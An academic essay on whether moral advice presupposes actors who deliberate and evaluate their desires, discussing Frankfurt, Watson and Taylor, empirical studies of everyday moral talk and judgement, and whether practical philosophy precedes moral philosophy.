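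Karl deliberates, and the philosopher Candace Vogler would find nothing irrational in how he does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she holds that someone with a reason to do something at least almost always has a means–end reason, which shows the act to be a step towards completing some larger action or a part of it. Someone who chops hazelnuts because she is making a salad has such a reason. Vogler thinks other kinds of reason exist but are optional, so a person can be thoroughly vicious without reasoning badly. Christine Korsgaard, whom the same article contrasts with Vogler, believes that acting at all commits a person to considerably more.

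It is still doubtful that Karl can take moral advice. He can use a tip that the rise will repay his lost wages by March. If a colleague tells him that he ought not to leave a patient in pain, he can treat that only as a warning of trouble that might cost him money. He has no end that general advice such as "look after your patients" could help him to specify. The colleague will probably still call him callous, and whether that is fair depends on what Karl is able to do. If he could treat a patient's pain as a reason but never bothers to, he has the capacities that premise 2 requires and is failing to use one of them. If he could not, he meets only half of the premise, because he can deliberate but cannot judge his one end to be better or worse than any other, let alone unworthy of him, which is the kind of judgement that Charles Taylor calls strong evaluation. Ines was already judging better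 and worse when she looked for the *best* account of what caring for her patients involves.

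## How an actor evaluates desires and ends

Karl, the nurse who wants only money, likes coffee and prefers the early shift. To like something is to enjoy it, and to prefer it is to put it ahead of something else. Karl can do both without any view on whether coffee or the early shift is good. Approval comes closer to evaluation, but people also approve and disapprove out of habit, without judging the thing to be good or bad. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, describes someone who grew up thinking divorce was wicked and still recoils from it, although he no longer sees any reason to stay married.

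An actor who evaluates judges by some standard, so she can be mistaken in a way that Karl cannot be in preferring the early shift. The evaluations that matter most for premise 2 concern what the actor herself wants. In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Charles Taylor each tried to say what people do when they judge their own desires. Watson and Taylor developed their accounts partly in response to Frankfurt's.

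### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A doctor who treats drug addicts might think he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. Another man wants to concentrate on his work and also wants this desire to be the one that moves him to act.

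Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act his will. The man at his desk has a view about what his will should be, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The doctor has a second-order desire but no such volition, because he does not want the craving to move him.

Frankfurt calls an actor who has no second-order volitions a "wanton". He counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks some adults may be. The wanton is a clear case of an actor who deliberates without evaluating. He can reason very well about how to get what he wants, and put off one pleasure for another, but he does not care which of his desires moves him to act.

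To show what the wanton lacks, Frankfurt imagines two addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom always end up taking the drug. One hates his addiction and struggles against it. The other, a wanton, may also have some desire not to take the drug, perhaps through conditioning, but he doesn't care which desire prevails. The unwilling addict wants the desire not to take the drug to prevail, so he can say that he takes it against his will, even though the craving is, in a plain sense, his own.

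Frankfurt sets few conditions on how people take sides among their desires. In a footnote, he says that second-order volitions express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences". People may form them capriciously and need not form them from a moral point of view. By Frankfurt's definition, a man who wanted, for no reason, to be moved by spite would be a person. Frankfurt describes an attitude that people take to their desires, but not the standard by which they judge them.

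### Valuing and wanting

Watson objects that a desire about a desire is only one more desire. The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the second desire to prevail over the first. If he could be indifferent to which of the first two prevails, he could be just as indifferent to whether the third is satisfied. Watson says that adding higher-order desires only increases "the number of contenders".

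Frankfurt saw that the series of higher-order desires could go on forever, but replied that it need not. When someone commits himself decisively to a desire, he has decided that no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson finds this reply arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to go on. If commitment is more than another desire, then it explains which desires are the person's own, and there was no need to rank desires into orders.

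Watson's alternative comes from Plato, who treated reason as itself a source of motivation. On this view, to value something is to think it good, and thinking it good gives a person some desire for it. But people also have desires that do not come from thinking anything good. Watson's examples are a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath and a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The mother sees nothing in favour of drowning the child, not even a small advantage that other considerations outweigh.

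A person can also have a lasting desire and see no value in satisfying it. Watson compares a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil with one who has decided that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life. Both abstain, but the first believes he is losing nothing, while the second thinks he is giving up something good for something better. An observer who recorded only their actions could easily miss this difference.

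Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends he would put forward, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. This explains the special standing that Frankfurt wanted for some desires. A person can reject one of his values, but only by appealing to others, and if he rejected them all he would have no point of view left from which to judge anything. Watson also corrects Frankfurt's account of how people deliberate. They usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, rather than by inspecting their desires and choosing among them, and they may settle on a course they had never wanted before.

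Watson later found a gap in this account, which he describes in his introduction to *Free Will*. The state in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* conditions its citizens to want the lives it assigns them, yet they might have exactly the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. Watson admits in a footnote that the problem affects his own paper too, since a conditioned citizen could sincerely recite conditioned values in a cool moment. He proposes that a free actor must also be able to criticise and change his values, and recommends Taylor on that subject.

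### Judging desires by their worth

Taylor published *Responsibility for Self* in 1976 and later revised it as *What Is Human Agency?* (1985). Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, calls it the only text Taylor devoted entirely to strong evaluation, although Taylor returned to the idea for forty years.

Taylor distinguishes two ways of evaluating desires. A hungry man who puts off lunch so that he can swim first is evaluating weakly. His only objection to eating now is that it would get in the way of swimming, and if he could swim on a full stomach he would not need to choose. A man who is tempted to run from danger but refuses, because running would be cowardly, is evaluating strongly. No change in his circumstances would let him give in to cowardice and also be brave. Taylor says that being desired is enough to make something good in weak evaluation, but not in strong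 evaluation, where the desire itself may be base or unworthy.

Strong evaluation needs a vocabulary of contrasts, since nobody can understand "courageous" without understanding "cowardly". The choice of words can also change what they describe. Taylor imagines a man who cannot stop eating cream cakes. At first he feels that his appetite degrades him. A friend then persuades him that his only real problem is cholesterol. He still wants to stop, but no longer for the sake of his dignity, and the struggle feels quite different to him. He may have shaken off a childish fear of punishment or, if the friend is wrong, lost sight of something that mattered.

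Taylor adds to Watson's account that people's deepest values are attempts to put into words a sense of what is important, and that any such attempt can be distorted or self-deceived. A person can therefore always re-examine even the terms she usually uses to judge everything else. But Taylor denies that she could simply choose her values. He points out that Sartre's student is in agony only because his mother and the Free French both already have a claim on him. If his choice created the claims, he could escape by declaring one of them void, and he could just as well create a tragic dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream.

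The line between weak and strong evaluation is less sharp than these examples suggest. In *Strong Evaluations and Personal Identity*, Laitinen discusses Taylor's example of a traveller choosing between an exhilarating holiday in the north and a relaxing one in the south. Taylor calls this weak evaluation, but exhilaration and relaxation are both good, whatever the traveller wants, whereas spending the fortnight wiggling one's toes in the mud of a nearby wasteland would have nothing to recommend it. Laitinen concludes that strong evaluations differ in kind from preferences that rest on desire alone, but only in degree from judgements about small values. The difference in kind is the one that matters for premise 2. An actor who can see, even if so far only about holidays, that wanting something does not make it good has drawn a distinction that Karl has not.

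Taylor goes further, holding that strong evaluation is part of being a person. He argues that someone who could only weigh desires would lack the depth to be a friend, a lover or a confidant, and that we could not see such a being as a normal human subject. But someone who lacks that depth could still sign a lease, plan a burglary or ruin a business partner. Taylor's argument helps explain what human relationships require, but it does not show that someone must evaluate strongly in order to act.

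### Addicts, backsliders, Huckleberry Finn and a decent mechanic

Frankfurt's third addict is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to renew the craving if it faded. He could not stop if he tried, but he takes the drug partly because he wants the craving to move him, so Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for taking it. Watson would need to know whether the willing addict believes that a life with the drug is a good one or merely enjoys wanting it, since only the belief would count as valuing. Taylor's distinction also divides the unwilling addicts. One may feel that his habit degrades him, while another hates it only because it is expensive. Both are persons in Frankfurt's sense, but the second has so far judged his craving only by how it interferes with his other desires.

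Weakness of will is acting against one's own better judgement. Suppose a smoker who has resolved to give up accepts a cigarette at a party, and a kleptomaniac who despises stealing pockets a pair of gloves. Most people would blame the smoker, at least mildly, and excuse the kleptomaniac. Yet both acted on a desire that they do not value and do not want to be moved by. Watson concedes in a footnote that separating valuing from desiring is not enough to distinguish weakness from compulsion, and that one must also examine what people mean by the strength of a desire. An actor who deserves blame must therefore have some power to act on her evaluations as well as the ability to make them. This is compatible with Premise 2, which states only a necessary condition for moral judgement.

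Huckleberry Finn raises a different difficulty. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim, an enslaved man, escape down the Mississippi. Huck has grown up believing this is theft, and he sets off to report Jim. When two armed men ask him who is on the raft, he lies to protect his friend, and then feels he has done wrong. Frankfurt mentions people who intend to be nasty but are moved by kindness. Huck's case is close to this, except that he intended to do what he thought was right.

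By Watson's definition, Huck resembles the kleptomaniac, because he acts on a desire that conflicts with his judgement. Few readers would accept the comparison. Watson could answer that Huck's belief about theft comes from his upbringing, like the horror of divorce, and was never one of his values. But the man who recoils from divorce has a judgement of his own that opposes this feeling, while Huck has no such judgement and thinks he is wicked. Taylor's account can explain Huck better, because it allows that people have a sense of what is important which they have put into the wrong words, or into none. Huck may see that he owes Jim loyalty even though, in the only moral language he knows, Jim is owed none.

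Huck satisfies premise 2 because he can evaluate and does, though badly. But readers admire him for responding to something about Jim that he could not have defended in an argument, rather than for his evaluating. A moral philosopher who wants to praise Huck therefore has to presuppose an actor with more to him than the judgements he can state.

Suppose a mechanic, Tom, charges people only for work he has done, helps his neighbours, and has never wondered whether he ought to have different desires. Frankfurt says that people can live up to their second-order volitions without thinking about it, but if Tom has no such volitions, he is a wanton, even though his inclinations are pleasant. Watson's account suits Tom better, since he only has to think that cheating a customer is not worth doing, and need not think about himself. Taylor could say that Tom's evaluations show in how he reacts. If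 Tom found that he had overcharged a widow, he would be ashamed, whereas a mechanic who merely preferred accurate bills would be annoyed.

### Flanagan's objection to Taylor

Because of people like Tom, Owen Flanagan thinks that Taylor over-intellectualises persons. According to Meijer, Flanagan takes a strong evaluator to be someone with well-developed capacities for specifically ethical assessment, and holds that a person can get by without them. Normal people simply act on their desires, and even thoughtful people plan their holidays by asking what they would enjoy. Flanagan thinks it would be "excessively moralistic" to want them to do otherwise. He adds that if Taylor loosens the definition to include anyone who judges desires as better or worse, a snob convinced that her clothes and social class are superior will count as a strong evaluator.

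Taylor's defenders have several replies. Meijer cites Ruth Abbey, who points out that Taylor never claimed that every choice involves strong evaluation, so choices about holidays and itches are not counterexamples. Nicholas Smith replies that moral principles are only one kind of standard that a strong evaluator can use. Taylor himself says that the language of strong evaluation can be aesthetic, so he can count the snob as a strong evaluator. Laitinen adds that strong evaluations may be implicit and more or less reflective. This answers the complaint about intellect most directly, because it lets Tom count as a strong evaluator even though he has never put a standard into words.

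That last reply creates a problem, because in the 1976 paper Taylor distinguished the strong evaluator from the simple weigher of desires partly by articulacy. The strong evaluator has a language in which to say why one option is higher. If a person can evaluate strongly without saying or thinking anything of the kind, something else has to separate strong evaluation from strong feeling. Shame is a plausible candidate, since a person who is ashamed takes himself to have fallen short of a standard. But as Taylor acknowledges, people can also feel guilty about things they sincerely judge to be harmless, so shame is only fallible evidence.

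In another defence, Meijer argues that Taylor imagined the simple weigher to show what human life would be like without strong evaluation, not to describe a psychological type. This removes Flanagan's worry that no actual person fits the description, but it also makes Taylor's thesis harder to test, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not fully human.

Paul Johnston, another critic whom Meijer discusses, argues that strong evaluation is avoidable. Someone who wants above all to be famous can judge her other desires by whether they help, and she may regard the wish for fame itself as a mere fact about her. People who reject ethics still have preferences, form intentions and make choices. Taylor replied in an interview by asking whether you would mind losing a preference. You might not mind losing a preference for ice cream, but most people would mind losing their concern about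 people being tortured, because they don't regard it as a mere preference. This reply appeals to people who already care, however, and Johnston's seeker of fame could be unmoved by the question and still act. Johnston is therefore right that actors can do without strong evaluation, though Taylor is probably right that very few of them do.

### Whether strong evaluation is already moral

Taylor's favourite examples are courage, honour, dignity and degradation, which might equally be used to introduce a newcomer to ethics. If the evaluating actor is by definition someone who makes such judgements, then the argument for priority is circular. Moral philosophers presuppose an actor who evaluates, but theorists of action have to use moral concepts to say what evaluating is, so neither field would come first. This would not trouble Taylor, who holds, in words Meijer quotes, that selfhood and morality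 are "inextricably intertwined themes". Calhoun, in *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation*, recommends Taylor to sociologists as a starting point for recovering an understanding of the self as a moral subject. A sociologist who takes that advice gains a richer idea of the person, but can no longer claim that the theory of the person comes before the theory of morals.

The circle is less serious than it might seem, because a theorist can say that actors distinguish noble desires from base ones without saying which desires are noble. An anthropologist can likewise report that villagers regard some foods as unclean without believing that any food is. Taylor came to emphasise that strong evaluators suppose there is a truth about what is worthy, but a theorist can report that supposition without sharing it. Laitinen's dissertation, *Strong evaluation without sources*, keeps strong evaluation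 but rejects Taylor's further idea of "moral sources" as harmful or superfluous. The theorist of action therefore need not assume any moral conclusion she later hopes to support. She still needs the *concept* of worth, however, and if that is a moral concept, practical philosophy cannot have conceptual priority over moral philosophy.

Whether strong evaluation is a moral concept depends on how broadly "moral" is defined. As Meijer explains, Taylor follows Bernard Williams in using "morality" for the domain of obligation and "ethics" for the wider question of what makes a life worthwhile. Strong evaluation belongs to the wider domain, and Laitinen lists prudential, existential, aesthetic and spiritual kinds of worth alongside the moral. If moral philosophy is only about obligation, an actor can make strong evaluations that fall outside it. If it includes the good life, as it did for Aristotle,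 then even Watson's more modest account involves moral philosophy, since he defines values by reference to a good and defensible life. Frankfurt's second-order volitions are not a moral concept on any definition, although a moral adviser would have nothing to appeal to in someone whose volitions were all capricious.

Non-moral standards of worth are common. Clara, a concert pianist, notices that she wants to take a slow movement too fast because audiences clap louder when she does. She judges the wish to be vulgar. She does not think wanting the applause makes it good, and she could not rearrange the programme so that she both pandered to the audience and played the piece as she thinks it deserves. She could be wrong about the piece. Her judgement has all the marks of strong evaluation, even though playing too fast would wrong nobody.

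Suppose that Clara's brother falls seriously ill, and she goes on practising eight hours a day. Her musical standards may be flawless, but they don't settle whether he has a claim on her time, whether that claim outweighs the concert, or whether it would hold even if she never recognised it. Moral philosophers would still have to answer those questions, but they could discuss them with Clara because she already evaluates her desires. If a friend tells her that her brother deserves better than she feels like giving him, she will understand what kind of claim this is, because she tells herself the same about Schubert, whereas Karl would ask what he would have to give up.

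## How far people in fact deliberate and evaluate

Premise 2 limits moral advice and judgement to beings that deliberate and evaluate, and Vandenberghe thinks there are many of them. He writes that in everyday life actors evaluate, judge and criticise others all the time (*o tempo todo*), and constantly use moral language to denounce injustices of every kind. He wants sociologists to study how people ponder, evaluate and justify in ordinary situations. Psychologists and sociologists have done a fair amount of this work, and a good deal of it does not fit his claim that people evaluate all the time.

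His remark is about judging *other people*. Someone could criticise the neighbours all day and never ask, as Clara did at the piano, whether one of their own wishes was unworthy. Vandenberghe also uses "evaluate" broadly. He says that people may formulate their moral standards reflectively, follow them half-consciously, or only feel them, as in compassion or resentment. In this sense, a cyclist who resents a driver for cutting him up has evaluated the driver without deliberating.

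### Moral events and moral talk

*Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known attempt to count how often people commit or encounter moral and immoral acts. The researchers signalled 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their smartphones at five random moments a day for three days. Each time, they asked whether in the past hour the participant had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Of the 13,240 reports, 28.9 per cent mentioned such an act, with moral acts slightly more common than immoral ones. About half the events concerned care or harm, followed by fairness and honesty at about an eighth each.

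Anyone who reports having witnessed an immoral act has judged it, so the figure is some evidence that people evaluate. But the question supplied the category. A man who saw a teenager give up her seat on the bus may not have judged the act until he read the question about moral acts on his phone. The study also has some evidence of people evaluating themselves. Religious participants committed immoral acts about as often as the others, by their own account, but felt more guilt and embarrassment about them. And people who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than average to do something bad later, which psychologists call moral licensing. Some of them may have been keeping track of their good deeds and treating them as permission to do something bad.

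Bollich (2015) warns that self-reports are an inadequate substitute for measuring moral behaviour itself. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, tested how misleading they can be. In online surveys, 581 Americans estimated on average that 21.5 per cent of their daily conversation touched on morality. The study also used recordings from 542 other people, who had carried a device that recorded short clips at intervals. At least three trained assistants read each of the 50,961 transcribed clips, and only 4.7 per cent had moral content, even counting mere uses of words like "right" and "wrong". A language model trained on about 7,000 hand-labelled Facebook posts classified 2.2 per cent of 111,886 posts as having moral content.

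The samples were not representative. Atari and colleagues used the recordings they had, which came from people on a meditation course, breast cancer patients and their partners, recently separated adults, and people over sixty-five. They also point out that people think about things they never mention. The human coders agreed less about the Facebook posts than about the recordings.

The gap between 28.9 and 4.7 per cent is also smaller than it looks, because Hofmann's figure is a share of hours and Atari's is a share of short clips. If each clip had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of containing something moral, seven clips would have a 29 per cent chance of containing at least one. Moral talk surely comes in bursts, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but the two results could both be roughly right. A person might meet something morally notable every few hours and spend a minute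 or two talking about it. Evaluation would then be an ordinary part of life, even though people would be far from using moral language constantly.

### Letters of complaint and the sociology of justification

Vandenberghe takes his picture of the critical actor largely from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski. While interviewing managers around 1980, Boltanski kept meeting people whose firms had sidelined them and were pressing them to resign, and who spent most of their time building a dossier to prove the injustice. He describes the study that followed in Boltanski (2008), *Kritiske handlinger, krav om retfærdiggørelse og bearbejdning af sociale modsætninger* ("Critical actions, demands for justification and the handling of social contradictions"). He and his colleagues obtained the letters denouncing injustices that the newspaper *Le Monde* had received over three years, some with up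 to forty pages of documents attached, and coded them on more than a hundred variables. Because journalists had told them that many of the writers were mentally disturbed, they also asked a panel to read the letters and rate each writer from 1 to 10 on how normal or mad they seemed, then looked for what correlated with the scores.

Writers seemed normal mainly if they presented the wrong as affecting a whole group, or everybody, and if the victim, the wrongdoer, the person complaining and the judge were clearly different parties. They seemed mad if they complained of a wrong done to themselves and accused a relative or someone close to them. Many of the writers who scored badly had tried to meet these standards, by inflating a private quarrel into a public cause or by disguising how well they knew the accused. Boltanski concludes that they had the same sense of what is normal as everyone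 else and were only worse at applying it.

The panel's standard applies to public complaints, and people's private sense of injustice does not follow it. In *Moral punishment in everyday life*, Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues found that people's desire to punish a wrongdoer rose with their closeness to the victim and fell with their closeness to the wrongdoer. A French inquiry, Lévy (2026), *Dire et réfléchir l'injustice*, includes phrases such as "my father disinherited me", "people who sleep in the street", an undeserved bad mark at school, and "the death of my husband". *Le Monde*'s readers would probably have found the daughter's complaint a little odd, although she may well be right about her father. The widow's complaint involves no wrongdoer.

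People who write to newspapers about injustice are hardly typical, so their letters don't show how often other people complain. The letters are better evidence of what people know how to do when they complain. Boltanski later developed a theory of that ability with the economist and sociologist Laurent Thévenot. Boltanski and Thévenot (1999), *The Sociology of Critical Capacity*, summarises it in English. The theory starts from the idea that people in a dispute have to give reasons of an acceptable kind, so "I don't agree with you because I don't like your face" will not do. A reason is acceptable if the speaker could still defend it no matter who joined the discussion.

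Boltanski and Thévenot distinguish six "orders of worth" from which such reasons come. Suppose Ines's ward can give only one nurse Christmas Day off. The longest-serving nurse might claim it by seniority (the *domestic* order). Others might propose a rule that treats all staff as equals (*civic*), offer to buy the day from a colleague (*market*), or suggest releasing whoever the ward can most easily spare (*industrial*). The remaining two orders are fame and inspiration, but being well known or creative would not persuade anyone to give a nurse the day off. The ability includes knowing which reasons suit which situation and moving between them, as when the same nurse argues from seniority about Christmas and from efficiency about the drugs trolley.

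They built the model from observed disputes, classic works of political philosophy and modern handbooks for people who work in companies. They paired Rousseau with trade union guides and Adam Smith with *What They Don't Teach You at Harvard Business School*. This was an ingenious way to find the principles behind half-finished arguments, but it meant that they chose the philosophers before they had finished classifying the arguments. They set violent disputes aside, and they say that six is not a magical number. The model is therefore better support for the claim that people *can* justify and criticise by shared standards than for the exact list of six standards.

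Vandenberghe's own source gives almost no support to the claim that people deliberate and evaluate "all the time". It describes actors who are always able to criticise but mostly don't. Boltanski and Thévenot call disputes "necessarily transitory", because they interrupt what people were doing and nobody can live in a permanent crisis. The rest of the time, people coordinate through schedules, rules and familiar objects, without deliberate reflection. In love and friendship they even try not to keep track of who has done what. A man who suddenly realises that he has done the photocopying for twenty years has started calculating after a long time of choosing not to.

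### Judging first and finding reasons afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that the reasons people give have much to do with their judgements. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) sets out his social intuitionist model, in which someone who hears of an act immediately feels approval or disapproval, and that feeling produces the judgement. She looks for reasons afterwards, usually because somebody else wants to hear them, and she does so the way a lawyer looks for arguments to defend a client. Her reasons may change another person's mind, but mainly by prompting a new feeling in him. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way to a judgement against their first feeling, or come to feel differently by thinking a case over alone, but he thinks both are rare.

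Haidt's most famous evidence comes from interviews he conducted with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy around 2000 and never formally published. They told thirty American students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. About four in five students condemned the siblings. The interviewer then answered every reason the students gave, for example by reminding those who mentioned deformed babies that the siblings had used contraception. Many ran out of reasons but still held that the act was wrong, which Haidt called "moral dumbfounding".

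Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman re-examined the case in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015) and found that many participants did not believe the story. These participants thought that sex between siblings was likely to hurt someone, whatever the story said. Others held that incest is wrong whether or not it does harm, which is also a reason, even if an interviewer finds it unsatisfying. When the researchers set aside everyone who had one of these reasons, they found hardly anyone who was dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that ticking a reason on a list does not show that a person's judgement rested on it. They asked whether people had also produced the reason unprompted and would apply it to other cases. By that stricter test, a number of people did seem to be judging without a reason they could state.

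Royzman's point seems to me the more important of the two for anyone who wants to infer from the interviews that people judge for no reason. A student who distrusts an implausible story is reasoning quite well. But McHugh is right that the reason someone accepts afterwards need not be the reason she judged as she did. The interviews also concerned strangers in a story, and the students had nothing to decide. Even a perfect demonstration of dumbfounding would therefore be evidence about how people evaluate, and would show very little about how somebody like Ines deliberates over a strike.

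A Swedish experiment is more worrying. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions, used a conjuring trick to reverse the meaning of two of each person's answers, and then asked for an explanation of those answers. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. These people did have reasons, but those reasons cannot have produced their original answers.

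### Conduct without much thought

Stephen Vaisey brought a similar view into sociology and tested it on behaviour. *Motivation and Justification* (2009) uses a national survey that asked over three thousand American teenagers how they would decide what to do if they were unsure what was right. They could choose between doing what would make them happy, doing what would help them get ahead, following the advice of an adult they respected, and doing what God or scripture says. In long interviews, most teenagers could explain very little about how they told right from wrong. Yet the option they picked helped predict what they reported doing about two and a half years later, such as drinking, cheating at school or volunteering, even after Vaisey allowed for differences such as religious attendance and who their friends were.

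Vaisey compares the interviews to describing a suspect to a police artist and the survey to picking him out of a line-up. People who are bad at the first can be good at the second. He concludes that moral intuitions move people and that the reasons they state mostly come later. The finding about prediction is solid for teenagers' reported behaviour, but it does not settle how they made up their minds. A girl who picked "what God tells you" may have refused a drink without thinking, or after long thought about what God would want. The survey would record the same answer and the same refusal in either case. The study does undermine the habit of treating people who cannot explain their morality as though they had none. Tom, the mechanic who has never put a standard into words, would have seemed to have no moral views in Vaisey's interviews but would have answered the survey without trouble.

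Pierre Bourdieu offers the most developed theory of action without much deliberation. People acquire a *habitus*, a set of lasting dispositions, from the conditions in which they grow up. It gives them a feel for what to do, as when a tennis player runs to where the ball will land without calculating. Because people from similar backgrounds have similar dispositions, they act in similar ways without anyone planning it. The theory describes much of Ines's working day, including how she speaks to consultants and how she knows that a quiet patient is in trouble. It may also explain why some options never occur to her, so that she deliberates only about the rest.

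Bourdieu's best-known evidence is the survey behind *Distinction* (1979), in which 1,217 people in France in the 1960s answered questions about music, food, furniture and much else. Their tastes followed their class closely. But the survey did not include observations of people choosing. Clerks' sons and surgeons' sons may all think hard about what to study and still, on average, make different choices. Bourdieu also accepted that people may start calculating in a crisis, when their old dispositions no longer suit the circumstances. Vandenberghe complains that Bourdieu leaves little room for independent reflection on morality. Boltanski has a better objection to any sociology concerned only with the regularities behind action. His objection is that people often don't know what kind of situation they are in, and a theory that leaves out their uncertainty explains little about how they act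 in it.

### Talking to oneself

Margaret Archer, a British sociologist and critic of Bourdieu, asked people directly about their deliberation. She thought social life now changes too quickly for habits learned in childhood to be much of a guide, and that people get by through "internal conversation", in which they ask themselves what they care about and what they can do about it. For *Structure, Agency and the Internal Conversation* (2003) she interviewed twenty people at length. She described activities such as planning, rehearsing, mulling things over and having imaginary conversations, and asked whether they did any of these and about what. For a second book in 2007 she worked with a larger sample from Coventry.

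Nearly everyone recognised the activities but carried them out in different ways. Some needed to talk a plan over with family or friends before they trusted it. Others decided alone and acted quickly, and still others kept questioning their own motives and ideals. Archer also found people she calls "fractured reflexives", whose inner conversations made them more distressed and led to no plan. They are the most interesting group for premise 2 because they think about what to do, perhaps more than most people, but the thinking does not help them do it.

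Archer's method suits her question about *how* people deliberate, but it is a weak guide to how much they do. Anyone who hears a list of mental activities and is invited to talk about them will probably find examples, just as Hofmann's participants found moral events. Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt (2008) used a beeper to sample the inner experience of thirty American students at random moments. They found inner speech in about a quarter of the samples, though the share ranged from none for some students to most for others. Inner speech is not the same as deliberation, since people can talk to themselves about football and weigh up a decision in images. But the students who never reported inner speech are a reason to doubt that the ordinary actor constantly debates with herself.

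### Deliberating often, being able to, and having to answer

Whether any of this matters to the argument for priority depends on what premise 2 requires. It could require that people often deliberate and evaluate, only that they are able to, or, weaker still, that they are answerable, meaning that others can properly ask them for their reasons and that they treat the request as one they ought to meet.

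There is fairly good evidence that people don't deliberate and evaluate often. Moral talk is rare in the recordings, people justify themselves mainly in disputes, and much of the day is routine. If a study found that people spent a third of their waking lives deliberating, Vandenberghe's remark would be more plausible. But the finding wouldn't support premise 2, since people blame the daydreaming driver precisely for not thinking. So when sociologists cite habitus or Haidt to show that the actor of moral philosophy is a fiction, they refute a claim the argument doesn't need.

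The premise that people are able to deliberate and evaluate would be weakened by evidence that reasons make no difference to what they do, even when they have time, information and a decision to make. Neither Haidt nor Bourdieu claims this, and there is some direct evidence against it. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students to classes on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, and then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the other group's share did not change. The researchers say they don't know which part of the teaching caused the drop, and an optional video may have appealed more to feelings than to reasons. Still, a class that discussed reasons changed what some students bought. Archer's fractured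 reflexives suggest that the capacity can fail in particular people at particular times. That is a reason to excuse those people, as we excuse young children, but it does not count against the premise.

Almost nothing in these studies counts against answerability. Haidt's students could have told the interviewer that they needed no reason, and some presumably wanted to. Instead they offered one, gave it up when he answered it, and looked for another. The letter writers whom the panel thought mad had also tried to give their complaints an acceptable form. Answerability would be in doubt if the reasons people give had no bearing on what they think or do next. The Swedish survey comes close to showing this, since its participants defended answers they had never given. But when Strandberg and colleagues repeated the trick with political attitudes in 2018, they found evidence that people take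 on the reasons they give. Participants' views moved towards the false answers and were still there a week later, and the shift was larger if they had argued for those answers.

Answerability might be enough for a moral philosopher who only wanted to judge what people have done, since Ines can answer on Friday for snapping at a patient on Thursday. Advice also requires the capacity, because it comes before the act.

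## Must what moral philosophy presupposes be studied first?

Because Clara already deliberates and evaluates, her friend can tell her that her brother deserves better. The friend does not need a theory of deliberation to do so. Vandenberghe argues that because moral advice needs such actors, the study of them comes first. This inference depends on premise 4, that what a discipline presupposes comes before it, which is false as it stands.

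Moral philosophy presupposes many things. Nobody could promise, lie or apologise without language, and nobody could assault a being that had no body. If premise 4 held without restriction, moral philosophers would have to wait for linguists and physiologists, and probably for physicists too, since keeping a promise takes time and physicists study time. The premise would also undermine the conclusion that practical philosophy comes first, because people deliberate with brains, and mostly in a language they learned from others, so practical philosophers would have to wait as well.

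Defending the premise requires saying how deliberation and evaluation differ from lungs and grammar. A creature with no larynx or hands, who communicates by coloured light, might borrow a tool, signal that she will return it, and then decide to keep it. She would have broken a promise. If the tide had carried the tool away instead, no one would have broken a promise. Moral philosophers therefore presuppose some means of communication and some way of being harmed, but it hardly matters which. Acting for a reason is different, because it is part of what "breaking a promise" means.

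That gives a special place to the *concept* of acting for a reason, but not yet to the study of it. Six-year-olds know that "I didn't mean to" is an excuse, and magistrates regularly distinguish careless from deliberate damage without reading any philosophy of action. Moral philosophers may be able to rely on the same ordinary understanding, just as they rely on their ordinary command of English.

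Ordinary understanding sometimes fails, and then study does have to come first, but this is true of bodies too. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that newborns hardly felt pain. Anyone who wanted to know how badly this wronged the babies needed some physiology before any ethics. A better premise would therefore be that moral philosophers should first study anything they presuppose if people misunderstand it or disagree about it, and if correcting the mistake would change their moral conclusions. This is plausible, but to conclude from it that practical philosophy comes first, someone has to show that mistakes about action and reasoning are common and that they matter to ethics.

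### Wolff's science of willing, and Kant's reply

Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher between Leibniz and Kant, put a general study of the will before ethics for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Christian Wolff* (2006), he thought the sciences have a rational order, in which some truths are the basis for finding others. In his view, physics depends on general cosmology, and cosmology depends on ontology, the science of being in general. He gave practical subjects a similar structure. Natural law, moral philosophy and economics were special disciplines, while "universal practical philosophy", the subject of his 1703 thesis, dealt with volition in general.

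Wolff derived duties from this general study using the concept of perfection, by which he meant the harmony of many parts in a whole. When people perceive that an action makes them or others more perfect, they feel pleasure, which gives them a motive. In Wolff's view, to be obliged to do something is to have a motive connected with doing it. Everyone is therefore obliged to do what makes themselves and others more perfect. If Tom the mechanic learns to read wiring diagrams, his abilities fit together better and he enjoys the improvement, so on this account he was obliged to learn.

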